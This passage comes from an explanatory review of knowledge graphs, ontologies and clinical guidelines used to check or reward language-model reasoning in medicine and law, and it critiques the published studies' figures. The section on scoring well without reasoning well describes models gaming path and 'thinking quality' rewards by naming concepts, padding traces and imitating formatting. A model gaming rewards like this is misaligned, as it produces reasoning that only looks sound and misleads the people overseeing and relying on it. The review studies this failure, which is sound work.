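Under these definitions, the tool can miss many errors. It reports a missing error only when a concept has a path to the correct diagnosis but none to the model's answer, which is impossible when the model's answer is correct. The other two definitions are lenient because the tool lets paths run both ways between a disease and its symptoms, so any two diseases that share a symptom in the graph are connected. If the graph links both angina and pneumothorax to chest pain, and the model stepped from chest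 pain to angina in the 79-year-old's case, the tool would report neither a relation error nor a branch error.

Two developers who had helped design the tool tried it out. One found that the model often left out fever and wrongly chose an infection over a non-infectious disease. This weakness is plausible, but it doesn't fit the tool's definition of a missing symptom well. Fever counts as missing only if the graph has no path from fever to the model's wrong answer, and most infections cause fever. Either the graph lacks many links between fever and infections, or the program applies a stricter test than the published definition.

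The developer then added examples of similar cases to the prompt. The model corrected all eight wrong answers that matched the pattern, and accuracy rose from 81.5 to 84.3 percent, or about 15 more correct answers out of 530. Roughly half the gain therefore came from other cases. The second developer found that the model linked itching too readily to skin diseases, and raised accuracy to 85.5 percent with suitable examples. Neither developer tried unrelated examples for comparison, so part of the improvement may come from having any examples in the prompt.

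Six other AI researchers and students tested the tool and found it helpful for spotting patterns. But the evaluation did not measure whether physicians would agree that the errors the tool flagged were real, which matters most for a tool meant to replace some of their advice.

### Looking up definitions when a model is unsure

Another option is for a program to consult an ontology only when a model is uncertain. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji et al., 2026), a study with Microsoft Research, tested this with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 medical questions each from MedQA and MedReason. The model first wrote out its reasoning without choosing an answer, then used only that reasoning to judge each option as true, false or unknown. If it marked any option as unknown, a program looked up that option's definition and synonyms in SNOMED CT, and the model judged all the options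 again.

On MedReason, GPT-5.5 judged 96.2 percent of options correctly, up from 92.0 percent, and got 92.5 percent of questions right, up from 82.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 judged 93.4 percent of options correctly, up from 91.1 percent. The gains on MedQA were smaller, at one to two percentage points.

However, the published numbers don't fit the method. DeepSeek-R1 marked only 14 options in MedReason as unknown, so the second round should have covered at most 14 questions, which have 56 options in total. Yet the model improved by about 92 of the 3,996 options. GPT-5.5 marked 95 options as unknown and later got 64 of them right, but its total improvement was about 168 options. Either the second round covered many more questions than the paper describes, or some of the figures are wrong.

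The source of the improvement is also unclear. The paper describes judging each option separately in both rounds, but the printed prompt for the second round presents all the options together and states that exactly one is correct. That information alone could fix many errors. Ranjan and colleagues repeated the second round without SNOMED CT on 100 questions, and the model corrected only one more option. But GPT-5.5 marked fewer than one option per ten questions as unknown, so this sample probably contained only about ten such options.

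The published examples suggest that the definitions often contributed little. For a question about which X-ray view best shows a perforated organ, the lookup for "left lateral" returned a dental term. GPT-5.5 still classified the option correctly, and its output described the dental term as an apparent mistake. GPT-5.5 corrected 59 unknown options after a plausible lookup, but its output referred to the retrieved text for only 14 of them. Some of the remaining errors concerned treatment, which required guidelines that SNOMED CT does not contain.

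### Generating patients with known diagnoses

A diagnostic knowledge base can also produce test patients. To create DDXPlus, Fansi Tchango and colleagues used a commercial knowledge base compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers. It covers 440 diseases, and the team selected 49 related to coughs, sore throats and breathing problems.

A program draws a patient's age and sex from census data, then a disease according to how common it is in such people. Next it draws symptoms and medical history according to how often they occur with that disease. It treats most findings as independent once the disease is known, so their probabilities can simply be multiplied:

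> P(disease and findings) = P(disease) × P(finding 1 given disease) × P(finding 2 given disease) × …

The rule-based diagnostic program then receives all the findings at once and ranks the possible diseases. The result is about 1.3 million patients, each with a known disease, known findings and a ranked list of diagnoses. The true disease ranks first for more than 70 percent of the patients.

The researchers discarded every patient whose true disease was missing from the program's list, which makes the answer key look better than it is. They also raised any disease rate below 10 percent to 10 percent so that rare diseases would appear in the data. A disease that affects one person in a million each year therefore has the same weight as one that affects one in ten. A model that sensibly favours common diseases could score lower on such patients.

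The ranked lists let researchers grade more than the top answer. *H-DDx* (2025) compares models' lists of possible diagnoses for 730 DDXPlus patients with the diagnostic program's lists. It gives partial credit for a wrong diagnosis that is close to a correct one in the hierarchy of ICD-10, an international classification of diseases.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, go further and test how each finding affects a model's choice. They selected eight findings for each of 500 DDXPlus patients and showed five open models every combination of them. For each combination they calculated a margin, v, which is the model's score for a diagnosis minus its score for the strongest rival. The interaction between findings a and b is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

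> I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

For example, suppose the margin for pneumothorax is 0 with neither finding, 1 with chest pain alone, 2 with a previous pneumothorax alone and 5 with both. The interaction is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2, so the two findings together raise the margin by 2 more than the sum of their separate effects.

Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest interactions and found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions involved absent findings. In some, the absence of recent travel made a model favour an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The sample was chosen to include many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 does not estimate the overall error rate. Some verdicts may be debatable, because the absence of travel should favour asthma if the main alternative is a disease that people catch abroad.

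The same approach can reveal changes that grading only the answer misses. When Liao and colleagues removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, from one patient's record, Qwen2.5's margin for that disease fell sharply but its answer stayed the same. In a similar test, BioMistral changed its answer. These models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters and diagnosed only 55 to 74 percent of the DDXPlus patients correctly, so larger models may use evidence differently.

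### DXplain against language models

Feldman and colleagues, whose laboratory develops DXplain, compared it with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses. The table shows how many lists included the correct diagnosis.

| Information provided | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results | 20 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
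| With laboratory results | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

None of the differences were statistically significant, but the systems missed different cases. Counting every version of the input, at least one system found the correct diagnosis in 33 of the 36 cases. DXplain could therefore suggest diagnoses that a language model overlooked, but its failure to list a diagnosis would be weak evidence against that diagnosis. In one case, DXplain ranked aortic dissection, a tear in the body's largest artery, too low because its knowledge base treated three weeks of chest pain as stronger evidence against the condition than it was.

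DXplain accepts only findings from its own vocabulary, so three physicians marked up each case before the researchers entered it. In a sample of cases, all three marked 91 percent of the clinical findings. But they often disagreed about which findings mattered for the diagnosis, and half of the findings in that category were marked by only one physician. If a checker penalised a model for ignoring a relevant finding, the penalty would therefore often depend on which physician's opinion the checker used.

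The language models in this comparison date from March 2024. Newer models are better at final diagnoses but still do poorly at listing the alternatives. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* describes an April 2026 study in which models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had complete information, but failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80 percent of the time. The study did not include DXplain, so it doesn't show whether DXplain or the newer models would produce the better list.

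### Guidelines as decision trees

A clinical guideline often tells doctors which facts to check, in what order, and what to do in each case. When it is written as a decision tree, a checker can compare the model's next step with the one the guideline specifies. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turned 55 cancer guidelines of this kind into 7,747 multiple-choice questions and tested 25 models. GPT-4.1 did best, and models specialised in medicine did poorly. But the test grades only the chosen option, and the paper's sample question contains its own answer. The question includes a plan to start arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy, then asks which consolidation therapy is appropriate.

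Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, grade the steps too. GPT-5.2 converted 2,274 guidelines into decision trees and wrote a patient case for each path through them. The models under test received the guideline and a case, and had to list their decisions in order. GPT-5.4 Mini scored how well each of these steps matched each reference step, from 0 to 1. A program then aligned the two sequences without changing their order and calculated a path cost:

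> path cost = average of (1 − match score) over the aligned pairs of steps

If a model reproduces the first and last of three reference steps but leaves out the middle one, the aligned pairs get penalties of 0, 1 and 0, and the path cost is their average, 33 percent. The table shows results for four of the 16 models on 7,458 cases.

| Model | Path cost (lower is better) | Correct final decisions |
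|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 65.1% |

GPT-5.4 followed the guidelines most closely but made fewer correct decisions than Claude or Qwen3. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a smaller Qwen3 model both made 63.0 percent of decisions correctly, but the reasoning version had a much higher path cost (50.2 percent against 34.3 percent). Part of this difference may reflect style, since extra steps raise path cost even when they are sound. All the models did worse when they had to ask for the patient's details one at a time. Claude was the most accurate in that setting, at only 45.4 percent.

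A language model, not experts, produced the reference paths. Chen and colleagues found problems in fewer than 0.5 percent of the paths from 500 guidelines, but language models did part of that inspection. *CPGPrompt* (2026) also uses a language model to turn guidelines into trees, and reports that the model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet. The researchers checked every tree by hand, which seems sensible if a tree is to serve as an answer key.

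Coded guidelines can also show whether a model fails at applying rules or at reading the patient's record. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a program and a language model the same structured data about lung cancer patients and had both choose which of nine treatment scenarios applied. The program's choice matched the clinicians' treatment plan 79.9 percent of the time. The model's choice matched 38.3 percent of the time when its prompt only listed the scenarios, and 59.5 percent when the prompt included the guideline's rules. Asking the model to reason step by step did not improve the exact match (58.3 percent), but it then chose the right broad group of scenarios as often as the program did (94.2 percent).

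The models in this study had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might apply the rules better. The program's remaining disagreements with clinicians aren't necessarily mistakes, since doctors sometimes have good reason to depart from a guideline.

The program's agreement with clinicians also depended on the quality of its input. Agreement fell to 67.0 percent when a language model extracted the structured data from the patients' records. It fell to 24.7 percent when the program instead received a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the cancer's stage, although the rules had not changed.

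## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the knowledge base?

Models trained with rewards from a knowledge graph generally answer more medical questions correctly, including questions that require longer chains of facts than those in training. It is less clear whether checking their steps causes the improvement. In one comparison, rewarding correct answers alone produced most of the gain. In another study, a model became much better at recognising valid paths but worse at summarising patients' diagnoses. Several published rewards count concepts without testing how the model connects them, so a bad argument can get a high score.

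### Turning a check into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score depends only on the final answer, so an attempt with four good steps followed by a mistake gets no credit. A process reward also scores the steps. A knowledge base can supply this reward automatically, which avoids paying people to label each step.

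Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

> advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, use a simple reward of this kind. A language model wrote each of their questions from a path in UMLS, and that path then serves as the reference for the reasoning:

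> total reward = answer reward + path reward
>
> path reward = 1.2 × coverage, plus 0.3 if the trace names at least two concepts on the path
>
> coverage = path concepts named in the trace ÷ all concepts on the path

A right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 1. The path reward cannot exceed 1.5, and the program reduces it if the trace repeats itself. The paper's appendix describes this step as verifying the facts in the trace, but the published formula only checks for words from the concepts' names.

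For example, the invented patient with a *Bacteroides* infection takes warfarin, and the question is which complication to watch for during treatment. The reference path runs from *Bacteroides* to metronidazole, which treats the infection, then to warfarin, whose effect metronidazole strengthens, and then to bleeding.

| Trace | Answer | Path concepts named | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, but calls *Bacteroides* "the infection" | Right | 3 of 4 | 1.3 |
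| Claims that metronidazole weakens warfarin | Right | 4 of 4 | 1.6 |
| Names every concept but picks the wrong complication | Wrong | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Sound, but names only bleeding | Right | 1 of 4 | 0.4 |

The trace that reverses the drug effect scores highest because the formula doesn't account for relations. The wrong answer also scores higher than the right answer in the last row.

### Longer paths than the model practised on

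Kansal and Jha trained Qwen3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on questions from paths of one to three steps. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 19,660 questions with written-out reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on another 5,000 questions. They then tested the model on 3,675 questions from paths of two to five steps.

The finished model answered 83.6 percent of them correctly, against 76.0 percent for a version trained only by supervised fine-tuning on all the training questions. The gain was 7.5 percentage points on four-step questions and 11.1 points on five-step ones, although the model had not practised on either. It also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading general models at the time, on the longer questions. Shuffling the wrong options lowered its accuracy by only about one point, so it had not simply learned where the correct answers tend to appear.

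However, the training and test questions were written from the same graph by the same method, which gave the trained model an advantage over the general ones. Most test questions also shared at least one fact with the training set. Kansal and Jha checked whether this overlap helped and found no clear trend.

A longer path doesn't necessarily make a harder question, either. The model did best on five-step questions, at 89.3 percent. In a published example, a 17-year-old with bone cancer needs help with nutrition and muscle mass during chemotherapy. The correct option is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus. The reference path passes through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, a cancer drug, but neither is needed to answer the question, and neither appears in the question or the model's trace. The trace wrongly describes the 17-year-old as "not yet of childbearing age". The model still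 answers correctly, and the path reward would not register the error.

### How much does the path reward add?

Kansal and Jha compared different rewards on the smaller Qwen3 8B. The "plain" answer reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the "penalised" version is 0.1 and −1.

| Reward after supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
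| Plain answer reward only | 79.5% |
| Penalised answer reward only | 79.5% |
| Path and plain answer reward | 68.0% |
| Path and penalised answer reward | 82.2% |

The best combination of rewards gained 11.3 points, but the penalised answer reward alone gained 8.7. The path reward therefore added 2.6 points. This comparison was not published for the 14B model, so its larger gains can't be credited to the path reward alone.

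The fifth row is hard to explain. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only the differences between rewards matter. A right answer scores 1.0 more than a wrong one under the plain reward and 1.1 more under the penalised one. The two rewards should therefore train a model almost identically, and they did when used alone. But when each was combined with the path reward, the results were 14 points apart. Either the experiments used weights that the formulas don't show, or the results vary a lot between training runs. Kansal and Jha give one figure per reward and no margin of error, so a gain of under three points is weak evidence that the path reward helps.

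In their experiments without supervised fine-tuning, however, adding the path reward to the plain answer reward lowered accuracy by two to three points, whether the model was trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 24,660 questions.

*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, used a graph built from a single textbook. Language models extracted the facts, and two other models rejected 1,843 of the first 8,000. On questions of three to five steps, Qwen3 14B scored 78.1 percent before training, 87.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 89.5 percent after reinforcement learning with a path reward. No version was trained on answers alone, so the last 2.2 points could come from the path reward or simply from more training.

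### Rewarding the links between concepts

Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, use a stricter reward that also checks how the model connects concepts. Their reference for each case is a "critical evidence graph", made of triples that each join two concepts by a relation. A language model extracts triples from the trace, and a program calculates three terms:

- **Node coverage** = the average, over all reference concepts, of the similarity to the closest concept in the trace.
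- **Structural correctness** = reference triples found in the trace ÷ all reference triples.
- **Chain completeness** = reference triples in the largest connected group found in the trace ÷ all reference triples.

The total reward is a weighted sum of these terms plus credit for a correct answer and the required format.

In the warfarin example, the reference has three triples. The trace with the backwards drug effect includes all four concepts, so its node coverage is 1. Two of its triples are correct, so its structural correctness is 2/3. The wrong triple was the link between those two, which share no concept, so chain completeness is 1/3. An explicit, sound trace would score 1 on all three terms. Matching concepts by similarity also makes this reward more tolerant of synonyms than a word count.

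An algorithm built the evidence graphs from model-written explanations, not from an expert-built knowledge base. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an explanation for each case, and Mu and colleagues kept it only if it reached the correct answer. Three other models extracted triples from the explanation, and a program kept those that at least two of them had found. The algorithm then worked backwards from the conclusion and removed shortcuts. If the models agree on a triple, it is probably in the explanation, but it may not be medically true. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed graph could reinforce incorrect reasoning.

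The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B at each stage. AlphaMed started from the same model but learned from a reward based only on its answers.

| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | AlphaMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 61.6% | 72.0% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| MedBullets | 44.5% | 59.1% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| MedCase (open-ended) | 16.8% | 28.7% | 31.6% | No valid answers |
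| MMLU-Pro, health | 51.7% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 65.3% |
| DiagnosisArena | 35.6% | 47.5% | 50.2% | 37.2% |

Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added 2.6 to 4.6 points. Mu and colleagues report that without the three reasoning terms, reinforcement learning barely improved on supervised fine-tuning. Removing chain completeness caused the largest drop of any single term, one to two points. These comparisons use averages, though, and the published averages for MedCEG don't match its scores on the individual tests.

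Three language models also graded the reasoning behind correct answers. MedCEG averaged 8.64, the next best model averaged 7.89, and AlphaMed scored only 0.98 for logical coherence. In a sample of 500 traces, human experts' scores were within half a point of the graders' scores 73.6 percent of the time. Rewarding answers alone can apparently leave the written reasoning poor, although AlphaMed's training differed in other ways too.

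*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using a system where one model decides which specialised models to consult. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the accuracy of these decisions was 11 percent before training and 8 percent after training on outcomes alone. Adding a reward for consulting the right models raised it to 46 percent, while the accuracy of the final answers remained stable at 73 percent. In four of six settings, though, the combined reward gave better answers than training on outcomes alone.

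### Recognising paths and diagnosing patients

In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models by rewarding them for judging paths correctly rather than for their own reasoning. In the main task, a model read an intensive-care patient's notes and ten paths in UMLS, and had to pick the one path that ended at a diagnosis the patient had. It earned a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. They then tested whether this skill helped the model list the patient's diagnoses.

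They scored both tasks with ROUGE, which measures how much wording an output shares with a reference, here on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of shared words in the same order. Neither measures accuracy. If the reference is "type 1 diabetes", the wrong answer "type 2 diabetes" matches two of the three words, while a correct synonym may match none. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B.

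| Training | Picking one of ten paths (ROUGE-1) | Listing diagnoses (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on paths, then reinforcement learning | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Average of two models fine-tuned on paths | 63.2 | 21.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on diagnoses | Not reported | 22.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning on paths had already raised the first score to 52.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 85.0, but the resulting model was worse at listing diagnoses than the untrained one. Other variants did better on diagnoses. Averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models gave a tiny improvement, and the best path-trained version of Qwen3 8B scored 19.5, up from 5.7, although training directly on diagnoses reached 22.2. On MedQA's multiple-choice questions, path training raised Qwen3's accuracy from 44.2 to 57.0 percent and Qwen2.5's from 63.7 to 64.9 percent.

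Path training may mostly have taught the models a format. When choosing between two paths, Qwen2.5 scored 78.8 before any training and 34.0 after it was fine-tuned to choose among ten. A model that had learned to recognise a valid path should not get worse when it has fewer to choose from.

The scoring also rejected a correct answer. The model had to complete a path that began with "Elevated k", where K is the symbol for potassium. It answered "Hyperkalemia", the medical term for too much potassium in the blood. The graph's entry was "K excess", which means the same thing but shares no words with the model's answer. Khatwani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend scoring that recognises synonyms. If a training reward used the same comparison, a model would lose marks for using the normal medical term and would learn to write "K excess". The path is also weak reasoning, because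 it leads from elevated potassium, through a group of terms for chronic kidney disease, back to excess potassium.

### Why do the results differ?

The most important difference is probably what the model was rewarded for. Kansal and Jha, like the *MedCEG* team, rewarded a model for its own reasoning and for answering the question, which is close to what their tests measured. Khatwani and colleagues rewarded it for choosing from a list, then asked it to write a list of diagnoses from a patient's notes. Judging a path may be easier than finding one, as they argue, but a model can get better at judging paths without getting better at finding them.

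The studies also used different tests. Kansal and Jha used multiple-choice questions built from the training graph, while Khatwani and colleagues used real hospital notes and a score that penalises unexpected wording, so some of the fall from 21 to 13 might reflect a change in style. *MedCEG* is between the two, and reports gains on several established tests, one of them open-ended, but not on raw patient records.

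Kansal and Jha attribute the weak transfer in *Brittleness and Promise* to training that did not build from single facts to longer chains. This is plausible, but their own model was also twice the size and learned from written-out reasoning, so the order of training is only one of several possible causes. Testing their model on the same hospital notes would help separate these explanations.

### Scoring well without reasoning well

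Naming many concepts is the easiest way to exploit a path reward. Stephen and Jha describe a common failure in which a model writes ever longer traces and mentions the path's concepts by accident, though they don't report how often this happens. They subtract points for long traces and give the path reward only when the answer is right. In the warfarin example, their formula would score the wrong answer at −1, but it would still give 1.8 to both the sound trace that names three concepts and the trace that gets the drug effect backwards.

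People can also read more of the path into a trace than it contains. Stephen and Jha present one trace as moving from local interneurons (short-range nerve cells) to the cerebellum and then to voluntary movement. But neither interneurons nor the cerebellum appears in the printed trace, which mostly restates the correct option and explains why the others are wrong.

A model can also score well by copying. Kansal and Jha tried rewarding word overlap with an explanation written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without supervised fine-tuning and with all the training questions, accuracy was 65.8 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the answer reward alone. They concluded that the model was imitating the explanation's style. They also tried a "thinking quality" reward. Any trace longer than 20 characters earned half of it, and the rest depended on numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore".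 The model learned to produce these features without useful reasoning. When they combined this reward with the path, overlap and plain answer rewards, accuracy fell to 55.2 percent, below the 65.0 percent that the 8B model scored before any training. This is the clearest measured failure in these studies, although the run combined four rewards and the paper doesn't isolate the cause.

Averaging step scores can also hide a bad step. Suppose a grader gives the four steps of one trace 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and gives every step of another four-step trace 0.65. The first trace has the higher average, 0.70, although it contains a serious error. Multiplying the scores reverses the order, with 0.07 for the first trace and 0.18 for the second. But multiplication also lowers the scores of longer traces, so ten steps at 0.9 (0.35) score below three at 0.75 (0.42). *SCPRM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues,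 2026) combines the multiplied scores with an estimate of how much of the question the path still has to cover.

With Llama 3.1 8B, their grader scored the better of two paths higher 95.3 percent of the time on medical questions and 88.1 percent on questions about Chinese criminal law. An ordinary step grader did so 91.8 and 86.7 percent of the time. The difference on legal questions is within the variation between training runs. The grader guides a search through the graph and isn't used to train the model that answers, so these figures don't measure how often models learn to offset bad steps.

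In general, optimising reasoning traces against a checker can make them less informative, because the model learns to write whatever scores well.

Fixing one flaw in a reward can introduce another. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Stephen and Jha. It gives every right answer full marks, which protects a model that finds a different valid route, but it also gives wrong answers partial credit for naming concepts on the expected path. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) counts only complete triples, which should catch a backwards relation. But stricter matching can miss more correct steps, as *C-MIG* (2026) notes of word-for-word matching.

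The knowledge base may also be wrong. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, look for faulty facts before reinforcement learning starts. When their model gets a single-fact question wrong, a second model judges whether the fact is false, the question is bad, or the first model still needs to learn the fact. They report that reinforcement learning works better after this clean-up. Their models also reach 100 percent on the remaining single-fact questions, partly because the procedure removes valid facts that a model repeatedly fails to learn.

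### Checking steps against guideline text

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) checks reasoning steps against text from clinical guidelines, textbooks and research papers instead of a graph. For each question, a program retrieves relevant passages, and a large language model reads them along with the correct answer and labels each step right or wrong. A smaller model, also called Med-PRM, learns to predict these labels without seeing the correct answer. A trace gets the score of its worst step, so later good steps can't make up for a bad one.

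In one example, a trace includes the claim that a blockage in a fetus's urethra causes too much amniotic fluid, but according to the retrieved text, it causes too little. Med-PRM gave high scores to the first four steps and much lower scores from the step with this claim onward.

Text covers treatments and exceptions that a graph may leave out, and a model that reads it can recognise that "hyperkalemia" and "K excess" mean the same thing. But a language model decides what the text implies, as in the *GANDR* audit of legal answers, and the program may retrieve the wrong passage. In a comparison of 180 steps from just six questions, the labels correlated fairly well with those of medical experts, at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. A common alternative, which judges a step by whether continuing from it leads to the right answer, reached only 0.31 to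 0.34 on the hard questions.

Yun and colleagues also used the scores for training, but without reinforcement learning. They generated several traces per question and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the ones with the highest scores. Its average accuracy on a single attempt at MedQA fell from 68.8 to 67.2 percent. With 64 attempts per question, a simple majority vote raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 75.0 percent, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it to 79.2 percent. The original Llama reached 78.2 percent with the same weighting. The paper reports an improvement of more than 10 points for the fine-tuned model, but only about one point came from fine-tuning, and the rest came from choosing among 64 attempts.

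*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) used Med-PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning on questions with medical images. GPT-5-mini, a general model, gave better results on average when used as the judge instead. Med-PRM reads only text, so it could not catch a misread scan.

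## How much do these knowledge bases cover, and how often are they wrong?

Most expert-built knowledge bases cover a small part of their field, and few of their builders have published error rates. Experts write rules slowly, laws and treatments change, and experts often disagree about the right answer. When a knowledge base is used to check a model's reasoning, it misses errors on topics it doesn't cover, and false alarms can outnumber correct warnings even when the false alarm rate is modest. Language models can now draft entries cheaply, but people still have to find the mistakes in them.

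### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system can only apply knowledge that someone has entered. Experts often find it hard to state the rules they follow, so a programmer interviews them, writes down some rules, runs them on cases and asks the experts what went wrong. AI researchers call this process the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because it limits the size of a knowledge base far more than computing power does.

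Cyc is the largest attempt to build a knowledge base by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to record common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state because everyone shares it. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the initial plan was to encode the knowledge in 400 sample articles. Lenat's 1995 article, *CYC*, reports 100 person-years of work, about 100,000 concepts and about a million handwritten axioms. By 2023 the project had taken 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of assertions, according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). *Cyc*, Liu's critical history of the project, gives a total of 30 million rules at a cost of $200 million, or nearly $7 per rule. By these figures, one person added about 10,000 entries a year in the first decade and about 15,000 a year over the whole project, so four decades of better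 tools seem to have made the work only modestly faster.

Lenat and Marcus's examples show why each entry takes time. Cyc's staff read ordinary text and looked for knowledge the writer had taken for granted. If a sentence describes someone leading a horse into a barn while its head is still wet, readers know that the head belongs to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would write this down, generalize it to "animals have heads", look for exceptions and conflicts with existing entries, and decide in which contexts it holds. A good general rule saves a lot of work, and one about the biological classification of species replaced something like a hundred million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse". Hiring more people didn't speed up the work, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

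Knowledge bases also need updating after the first version. From 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. By the late 1980s XCON had about 10,000 rules, and Digital's engineers reportedly changed 40 to 50 percent of them each year as the company released new products. Without those changes, thousands of rules would have been out of date within a year.

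### Cyc as a checker of language models

Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, proposed in 2023 that Cyc could help reject false statements by these models. Each system would challenge the other's output, for example by trying to explain its negation. Cyc could also generate billions of common-sense statements to train language models on.

"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI: What LLMs might learn from Cyc" acknowledges that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that Cyc handles English less well than chatbots do. A checker would have to translate each claim into CycL, Cyc's logical language. When GPT-3 translated a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it wrote a formula in which the date touched the object.

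Cyc's conclusions would also need careful interpretation, because nearly all of its entries are true only by default. In one example, Cyc uses six rules, such as "people love their children", to infer that a parent who sees a daughter's first step is smiling. If each rule held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶), so a model that reached a different conclusion might be right.

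Cyc can also miss conclusions that follow from its entries. Its general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off around 2013 and relied on faster, specialised reasoners, which now number over 1,100. A verdict of "not covered" could therefore just mean that Cyc ran out of time.

Lenat died later in 2023, and nobody appears to have published a test of Cyc as a check on AI models' reasoning. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop of more than 50 researchers who want a new, open resource. It reports that Cyc continues but with restricted access, and that the public version, OpenCyc, contains only a small fraction of the whole. It also suggests using Cyc to generate tests of the individual steps and pieces of knowledge behind an answer. Restricted access is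 a serious drawback for this use because outsiders can't read Cyc's rules to dispute them.

Liu considers Cyc a failure because 40 years of work produced no evidence of general intelligence, and argues that the company's secrecy made things worse. Marcus, in *doug lenat 1950 2023*, notes that many people who know of Cyc dismiss it, but calls Lenat "light-years ahead of me" in symbolic AI. Liu's criticism doesn't rule out using Cyc as a checker, which needs only correct entries that apply to the claim, not general intelligence. However, Cyc has no results on public benchmarks, and without published figures for its coverage and errors, outsiders have no good way to tell how much to trust it.

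### Gaps in law and medicine

Catalogues of legal factors exist for only a few kinds of dispute. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) mentions trade secrets, divorce, internet domain names and police stops of suspected drug couriers, among others. Where no court or legislature has listed the factors, scholars may have to read hundreds of cases to compile them. Courts occasionally add factors as technology and social values change, so a catalogue can become incomplete.

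Even a complete catalogue of factors might apply to little of what judges write. The researcher Karl Branting observed that only a small minority of cases involve arguments from factors. He also found that most uncertainty concerns how to characterise the facts, which a factor catalogue takes as given. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply in *Theory and Practice in AI and Law* that courts debate the factors in landmark cases, and later judges simply cite those cases. This may well be true, but it doesn't help a checker, because a model that also just cites the landmark case gives no factors to compare with the catalogue.

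*On Measuring Semantic Preservation in Legal Ontology Learning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) cites an analysis in which 93.5 percent of legal ontology development was manual and 41 percent included no validation.

Medical catalogues are much larger, and researchers have audited them more often. A 2006 test at the Mayo Clinic found that SNOMED CT could express about 92 percent of nearly 5,000 common entries in patients' problem lists if users could combine its concepts. Checking a claim about a disease requires facts about it as well as a term for it, so coverage of reasoning steps is probably much lower. Audits have also found errors in the links between concepts. One from 2011 found that SNOMED CT's hierarchy classed some foot problems as pelvic problems. In 2001, Olivier Bodenreider reported that some chains of broader and narrower concepts in UMLS ran in circles, so a program that followed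 them would infer that a concept was broader than itself. Both resources have changed a lot since then, so these findings illustrate the kinds of error to expect but not the current rates.

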